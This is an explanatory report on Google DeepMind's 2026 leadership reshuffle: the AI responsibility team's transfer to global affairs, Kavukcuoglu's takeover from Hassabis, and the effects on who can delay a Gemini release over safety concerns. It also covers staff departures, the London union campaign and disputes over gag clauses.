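| January 2024 | 90% of Responsible Innovation | Trust and Safety | To bring the team to the centre of trust and safety work |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where models are built |
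| September 2026 (planned) | AI responsibility team, about 90 people | Global affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

The reply is consistent with part of what Google did in 2024, so the 2026 transfer is not a complete reversal. If Trust and Safety still belongs to global affairs, the team is joining colleagues who also test AI, and the two groups could share methods and avoid duplicating work. Testers who see many products may notice dangers that Gemini's developers miss, such as a harmless model becoming risky once Google connects it to email or search.

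The move conflicts with Pichai's reason for bringing the Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind, which was that responsibility staff would work better near the people who build models. Google hasn't explained why this is no longer true or why it doesn't apply to this team. Staff were worried about their distance from Gemini's developers, but Google's answer in 2026 was about how close the responsibility teams would be to one another.

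Google might be able to address the staff's concern about access by giving the testers a guaranteed date for receiving each new model, seats in Gemini's planning meetings and the right to see what has changed since the last version. Such rules might work better than informal contact, which depends on who knows whom. But Google hasn't published any such arrangement, so on the available evidence the staff have the stronger argument about access. The argument about independence is more evenly balanced.

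### The team's leader, offices and origins

No public source names the leader of the AI responsibility team before or after the transfer. Helen King is a plausible candidate because she was Google DeepMind's senior director of responsibility in April 2025, but her title doesn't prove she ran this team or moved with it.

Tom Lue is another possible link. He was the laboratory's general counsel and head of governance in February 2025. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, an undated profile, gives his later title as vice-president of frontier AI global affairs at Google DeepMind, overseeing its legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams. The profile doesn't show when he took that job. If he took it before the transfer, the laboratory had already put some of its safety staff and its policy staff under one executive, and the new arrangement is less of a break than it seems. If his title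 came with the reorganisation, he may be one of the people now responsible for the 90.

The evidence about the team's offices comes from job adverts, which are linked to the team only by inference. Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation (ReDI) group hired scientists for the kind of weapons testing that the AI responsibility team does. Google DeepMind's advert *Chemist (FTC - 12 Month Fixed Term Contract)* offered a ReDI post in Mountain View. In 2026, Effective Altruism's jobs board listed a ReDI vacancy for a principal virologist in Mountain View or New York.

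Google DeepMind used the word "Responsibility" in the titles of similar job adverts. The *Research Engineer, Responsibility (CBRN)*, advertised in 2025, could work in Mountain View or New York. The *Red Teaming Lead, Responsibility* would run the company's red teaming for frontier risks from New York.

All four posts were in the United States, so at least some of this testing was probably done there before the transfer. If so, the team wasn't simply a London group that Google moved to California. But four vacancies are too few to show where 90 people are based, and the laboratory may well have advertised similar jobs in London.

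The team may have grown out of the Responsible AI teams that joined Google DeepMind in 2024, but no public source traces staff from one group to the other. The similar names and the studies of chatbots' effects on people suggest some connection, though the laboratory could have built its weapons testing separately. Some of the 90 may have joined Google DeepMind in the 2024 transfer and left it in this one, while others may have worked for DeepMind since before the merger.

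### How a reporting line can move a decision

One engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time before he stepped aside. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to Mountain View, saying that the company remained committed to its presence in London and that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy.

The spokesperson's denial came less than three weeks before the news about the responsibility team. Google can keep its promise about London by leaving every employee in the same building. It can also respect the laboratory's autonomy while reducing its scope, because a promise about Google DeepMind's research doesn't apply to a team that Google has moved out of the laboratory.

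The transfer changed who can settle disagreements between the team and Gemini's developers. Suppose a chemist on the team wants two more weeks to test a new version of Gemini, but the developers want to release it on Friday. Before the transfer, both sides worked for Google DeepMind, so its head could delay the launch or tell the chemist to finish early. Now the chemist's managers are in global affairs, while the developers' managers are in Google DeepMind. The lowest-ranking person with authority over both is probably Pichai, to whom Google DeepMind's new head reports.

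This could help the chemist, because the head of Google DeepMind can no longer cut the testers' budget or give them a more obliging manager. But few disagreements about a two-week delay will reach Google's chief executive. The two organisations will negotiate most of them, and the developers will have an advantage because they control the model and the launch plan, and may know about a change that the testers don't. ASAT is better placed in this respect, because Shah could go to Dragan.

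Managers also influence tests long before a launch. They decide how many chemists to hire, whether to spend more on studying weapons or chatbots' psychological effects, and whether researchers may publish their findings. In its advert for the chemist, Google DeepMind called the job "pivotal in deciding when and how" it releases its most advanced systems, presumably because testers supply the evidence on which others decide. The people who direct the testers therefore influence releases too. For this team, that influence has passed from the laboratory to global affairs, unless Google changed its plan.

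Most public reporting on the team is from before the planned date of the move. There is no public confirmation of how many of the 90 moved, how many resigned, or whether the team still sees new Gemini models as early as before. The safety report for the next major Gemini model would be a useful sign if Google explains in it who ran the weapons tests and when the testers first had access to the model.

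## Who runs Google DeepMind, and from where

Google DeepMind had a chief executive in London until August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs it now, works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View and reports to Pichai. He already had most of the control over Gemini when Google announced the change.

### Kavukcuoglu's rise and his move to California

Kavukcuoglu studied at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and joined DeepMind in its early days. He started its deep learning team and led the work on DQN, a system that learned to play video games, and WaveNet, which generates speech. By 2025 he was the laboratory's chief technology officer.

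In June of that year Pichai gave him a second job, the new post of chief AI architect, to coordinate Google's AI products, according to Albergotti's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (2025). Pichai wrote in a memo that Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California and remain chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He therefore reported to Pichai in the new job and to Hassabis in the old one.

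Cai's August 2026 Reuters report, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, drew on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Four said that after the appointment, some of the laboratory's leaders lost influence and Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in deciding Gemini's direction. Five said that by August 2026 he had been overseeing model development for more than a year. Even before he left London, he was the laboratory's main contact with Google Cloud, the division that earns most of Google's AI revenue.

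Reporters disagree about when he moved. Cai wrote that he went to Mountain View in 2025 for the new job. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Straits Times, gives the year as 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, cited the Bloomberg report but wrote that he had moved "in the past year", which could mean either year.

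The simplest explanation is that Pichai announced the move in June 2025 and Kavukcuoglu took some months to complete it. June 2025 is the more reliable date for the decision, and no exact date for Kavukcuoglu's arrival in California is public. In all three accounts, he was there before he took over the laboratory.

According to Bloomberg, Gemini leader Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important project on AI coding, also moved from Britain to California.

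### The memos of 5 August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis each wrote to the laboratory's staff on 5 August, and Google published both messages. Pichai split the leadership into two jobs. Under the heading "AGI and science", he made Hassabis chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Hassabis would also continue to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Pichai made Kavukcuoglu senior vice-president in charge of the laboratory, overseeing Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and outside developers.

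Hassabis wrote that he was giving up his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to focus on the big picture. He would work with Pichai on AGI strategy and advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders from Platform 37, the laboratory's new London offices. He added that Gemini was in good hands with them and had been "for a while".

Kavukcuoglu is to "lead" and "oversee", while Hassabis is to "advise", "shape" and "influence". A Google spokesperson told Reuters more directly that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for the laboratory, Cai reported.

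Pichai didn't appoint a new chief executive. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice-president and doesn't have "a stand-alone CEO title", according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Some employees saw the lower title as a further loss of influence for a once-independent unit, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. One engineer told Nolan it was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

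The title probably matters less than the reporting line. As chief executive, Hassabis also had to answer to Google, and Kavukcuoglu has direct access to Pichai. But Hassabis founded the laboratory and led it for 16 years, which gave him a standing with Google that doesn't come with the job.

At a meeting of the whole lab the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff their daily work would stay the same. They also said several nontechnical teams would move into Google's corporate structure, two people told Cai. Three weeks later, news came of the AI responsibility team's transfer to global affairs, although that team does weapons testing, which is hard to call nontechnical.

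### Who is responsible for safety

Neither published memo contains the word "safety". Hassabis came closest when he wrote that it was critical to get the next steps right so that AGI "goes well for humanity", but neither he nor Pichai named anyone responsible for ensuring that.

Kavukcuoglu wrote a third memo, which Google didn't include in its post. In the passage Axios quoted, he told staff that their mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" had not changed. But his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the company's plans for Gemini, and he wanted the laboratory to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

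The people who ran safety work in July may have kept their jobs, even though the memos did not assign responsibility for safety. Executives rarely list every function in a memo about a reshuffle, and the 2023 merger announcements had not assigned safety either. But the memos gave Kavukcuoglu authority over nearly everything that ASAT tries to influence, without telling staff what he should do if a safety concern threatened the Gemini schedule.

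No public source states whom ASAT has reported to since the reorganisation, but judging from earlier evidence, its most senior manager below Pichai is very probably Kavukcuoglu, in Mountain View. If Shah still reports to Dragan and she still co-leads Gemini post-training, ASAT's reporting line runs through the Gemini organisation to Kavukcuoglu. If ASAT has since moved into frontier AI research, the line still runs to him, because he oversees both. The main alternative is that ASAT left the laboratory, which is unlikely because it is a technical team and Shah still seemed to be there in September.

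It is harder to tell whom Legg reports to. As chief AGI scientist, he could report to Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, or to Hassabis, whose new job is mostly about AGI. This matters because Legg led the AGI Safety Council in 2025. Reporting to Hassabis would protect him from pressure to release a model, but might leave him out of conversations about the release. He would be closer to those conversations if he reported to Kavukcuoglu, but he would then depend on the person with the strongest reason to want Gemini finished.

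### Why Google brought its Gemini leaders together

Bloomberg attributed the reorganisation to the laboratory's researchers still working on separate continents after the merger. People familiar with the matter said the separation complicated decisions and frustrated staff in both places. By August 2026, many of the leaders responsible for Gemini were together in California.

Google also had an urgent reason to speed up. Gemini 3 had put the company ahead of its competitors in November 2025, but new models from Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in July. The model was still unreleased when Pichai wrote his memo. Two of Cai's sources said internal tests had shown it trailing its rivals in areas such as coding.

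Distance was probably only one cause of the delay. Cai's sources also mentioned a shortage of computing power, disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, and bureaucracy that slowed releases. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed a failure to prioritise coding. One said that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chatbots. Putting leaders in one office might settle disagreements sooner, but it leaves many of the researchers where they were and wouldn't provide more chips or correct bad priorities.

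Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who no longer has an executive title, added to the pressure in April when he addressed hundreds of employees and urged the laboratory to move faster. One person told Cai that Brin had used his standing to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can improve itself without human help. If Cai's source is right, Brin has helped decide how quickly Google approaches one of the dangers in its Frontier Safety Framework, although he has no formal part in approving models.

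At an event in June, Brin said he would "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team, while Kavukcuoglu organised the groups and got them to deliver. Brin therefore directly pressures the person who now decides Gemini's priorities. London-based safety researchers might still reach Kavukcuoglu through Dragan, but no public source describes them having access comparable to Brin's.

Google rejected the idea that London had lost out, telling Bloomberg that the city remained an important hub for its AI talent and ambitions and pointing to the new office where Hassabis would work. A spokesperson also told Nolan that much of the laboratory's leadership would stay in London. Both statements can be true alongside Bloomberg's report, which was about the leaders who drive Gemini, because a laboratory can keep most of its senior scientists in London and still decide what goes into its main product in California.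 One person with direct knowledge told Cai that some London leaders had already lost influence over Gemini's technical direction because Hassabis was less involved and Kavukcuoglu had moved.

### Departures in London and California

London lost several well-known researchers in 2026. David Silver left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, as did his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. In August, Simon Bouton, who oversaw operational staff and had been at the laboratory for 13 years, was planning to join a London start-up, according to Bloomberg.

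The American side of the merger lost senior staff too. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the day Hassabis changed jobs, to start a company called Discovery Loop. Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, went with him, along with the Google engineer Sanjay Ghemawat and Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president at the laboratory. Noam Shazeer had left for OpenAI in June. Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had all been co-leads of Gemini, so Kavukcuoglu was the only remaining co-lead.

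Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of burnout, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get rich at a company about to go public. These reasons would apply in either city, so this was not simply a case of Californians replacing Londoners. The departures did concentrate authority, because several people who could once have argued with Kavukcuoglu as equals had gone.

They may also have made the laboratory less tolerant of research unrelated to Gemini. Three people told Cai that staff under some of the departing leaders had unusual freedom to pursue such work, and Google didn't immediately explain what would happen to their projects. None of the leaders named in these reports ran ASAT. But ASAT also does research that may not improve the next product, so its freedom depends partly on whether Kavukcuoglu wants to keep that kind of work.

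Kavukcuoglu may also influence how much computing power ASAT gets. Cai reported that senior people in Google Cloud expected his appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over the company's limited supply of AI chips. Safety experiments on large models presumably use chips from the same supply. This doesn't show that he will cut ASAT's share, and no public source gives its size before or after August.

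### Why Hassabis changed jobs

Hassabis and Google say the new role frees him to work on what he cares about most. Two people familiar with his thinking supported this account in Albergotti's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (2026), saying that he hadn't been forced out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Albergotti had interviewed him in June and found him uninterested in discussing Google's products.

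Hassabis had also been spending more time on public questions about AGI. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes his proposal for a standards body within the US government that would govern companies building the most advanced models. He modelled it on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. A chair with no product to launch has more time to campaign for such a body, and perhaps more credibility. His work with Legg at the DeepMind Institute fits the same interest.

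The less flattering interpretation is that Google displaced Hassabis because Gemini was late and he stood in the way of a more commercial laboratory. Reuters had earlier reported that he resisted some projects that could have earned Alphabet money or helped it compete, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. People elsewhere in the company saw Kavukcuoglu as more interested in commercial use, and one of Cai's sources said Brin supported him. Constantin adds that Hassabis demanded and won more control after Gemini's image generator failed in 2024. It would be odd for someone who didn't want executive power to fight for it two years before giving it up.

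Some staff thought Hassabis had been too distant from the work. An engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, regularly visited Mountain View and covered both time zones. Both accounts could be true, since a chief executive can work long hours in two countries without spending much time with the people building one product.

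By most accounts, Kavukcuoglu was already running Gemini when it fell behind, which weakens the displacement theory. If Pichai wanted to punish someone for the delays, he chose the wrong person and promoted the one most closely involved. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the announcement meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. Cai's sources broadly agree, and two of them said Hassabis had begun handing Gemini's management to his deputies soon after the project started in 2023.

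The people who described Hassabis's wishes were close enough to him to know them, but may have wanted to protect his reputation. The engineers who suspected a demotion had less reason to flatter him, but probably weren't present when Pichai made the decision. Hassabis may well have both wanted to go and lost power by going. Most likely, he had been withdrawing from a job he no longer enjoyed, and Google's problems made it harder to keep the arrangement informal.

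### Whether a chair can stop a model

A company's chair normally leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Google DeepMind, however, is a unit of Google, and Pichai appointed its new head, Kavukcuoglu, who reports to him. No public source describes a Google DeepMind board with the power to remove Kavukcuoglu or approve models. The London company DeepMind Technologies Limited has directors, but nothing links Hassabis's new title to any power they might have over releases.

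Suppose safety tests of a new Gemini model raise a concern shortly before its launch. Hassabis thinks Google should wait a month, but Kavukcuoglu thinks the existing safeguards are enough. As chief executive, Hassabis could have ordered a delay, and Kavukcuoglu would have had to persuade Pichai to reverse it. As chair, Hassabis can now only advise a delay. If Kavukcuoglu refuses, the launch goes ahead unless Hassabis persuades Pichai to stop it.

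This may exaggerate what Google lost in August. Kavukcuoglu had been reporting to Pichai as well as Hassabis since June 2025, so he could already take a disagreement to Pichai. There is no public example of Hassabis using his authority as chief executive to hold back a finished Gemini model for safety reasons. That authority might still have affected decisions even if he seldom or never used it, since staff may have prepared more carefully for a chief executive who could say no, but outsiders cannot measure that effect.

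Hassabis still has influence. He is Alphabet's chief scientist, a Nobel laureate and the best-known person in the company's AI work, and he wrote that he would continue to work closely with Pichai. A public objection from him would embarrass Google, and his resignation over safety would embarrass it even more. But threatening either works best if he does it rarely, so these threats are poorly suited to a dispute over whether a chemist needs another two weeks.

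Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned over Google's Pentagon agreement, doubts that this sort of influence is worth much. In an essay for Transformer, he wrote that Hassabis first wanted "trustless" safety guarantees when he sold DeepMind to Google, meaning they wouldn't depend on anyone's good intentions. Hassabis told his biographer that he later focused on building real trust instead, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up. Turner asked what this had achieved, since Hassabis had been there for every military contract the essay discussed.

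In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner described sending Hassabis a proposal for limits on military use, which experts in military and surveillance law had praised. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but it made no progress before Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon. Turner thinks that his efforts may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but that the contract had no effective restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

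Turner was a participant with a strong opinion, and the episode concerned a military contract rather than a model release. Hassabis may have won arguments in private that nobody has reported. But he was still chief executive at the time, with more formal authority than he has now, so the episode is a good reason not to assume that a respected founder can stop a decision the rest of Google wants.

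### The London staff's campaign for a union

Some of the laboratory's British staff want a formal say instead. Their campaign began in February 2025, after Alphabet dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons, and the Pentagon agreement of April 2026 strengthened it. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider the agreement. Nolan reported that Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the laboratory, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Like Turner's objection to relying on a leader, Kirsch's objection concerns the lack of limits that anyone could enforce against Google.

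In May, after a vote organised by employees, the unions Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of staff connected to the London office. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize", and the staff as a whole had not held an election. On 20 May Google refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The CWU welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* and expected a formal ballot within months.

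The talks didn't produce an agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which will decide whether they have enough support for a binding ballot. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED's report, a CWU officer said that managers had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed in the autumn to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. This access followed a new law on access to workplaces and doesn't amount to union recognition.

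The organisers want Google to withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries and to let staff refuse work on ethical grounds. Two employees told Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) that, in Google's legal view, a union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. If Google is right, union recognition wouldn't by itself give London's staff any say over a contract, let alone the release of a model. They would have to rely on the company's fear of losing people who are hard to replace.

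A related dispute concerns what researchers may say after they leave. Sofia Liguori, a former researcher who resigned over the military contracts, published an employment agreement that barred staff for life from criticising the company. Staff warned that the clause could silence concerns about AI safety, and Google said it would ease the terms for new recruits, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Steinhorn reported in December that the company was also looking at changing existing contracts. Looser terms could matter more to safety than a union agreement on pay, because a researcher whose objection fails inside Google could warn the public with less legal risk.

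At the start of December, the organisers expected a ballot soon, but no date was public. Steinhorn said the unions would represent 1,200 employees, compared with about 1,000 in earlier reports. The organisers hope more than half of them will take part.
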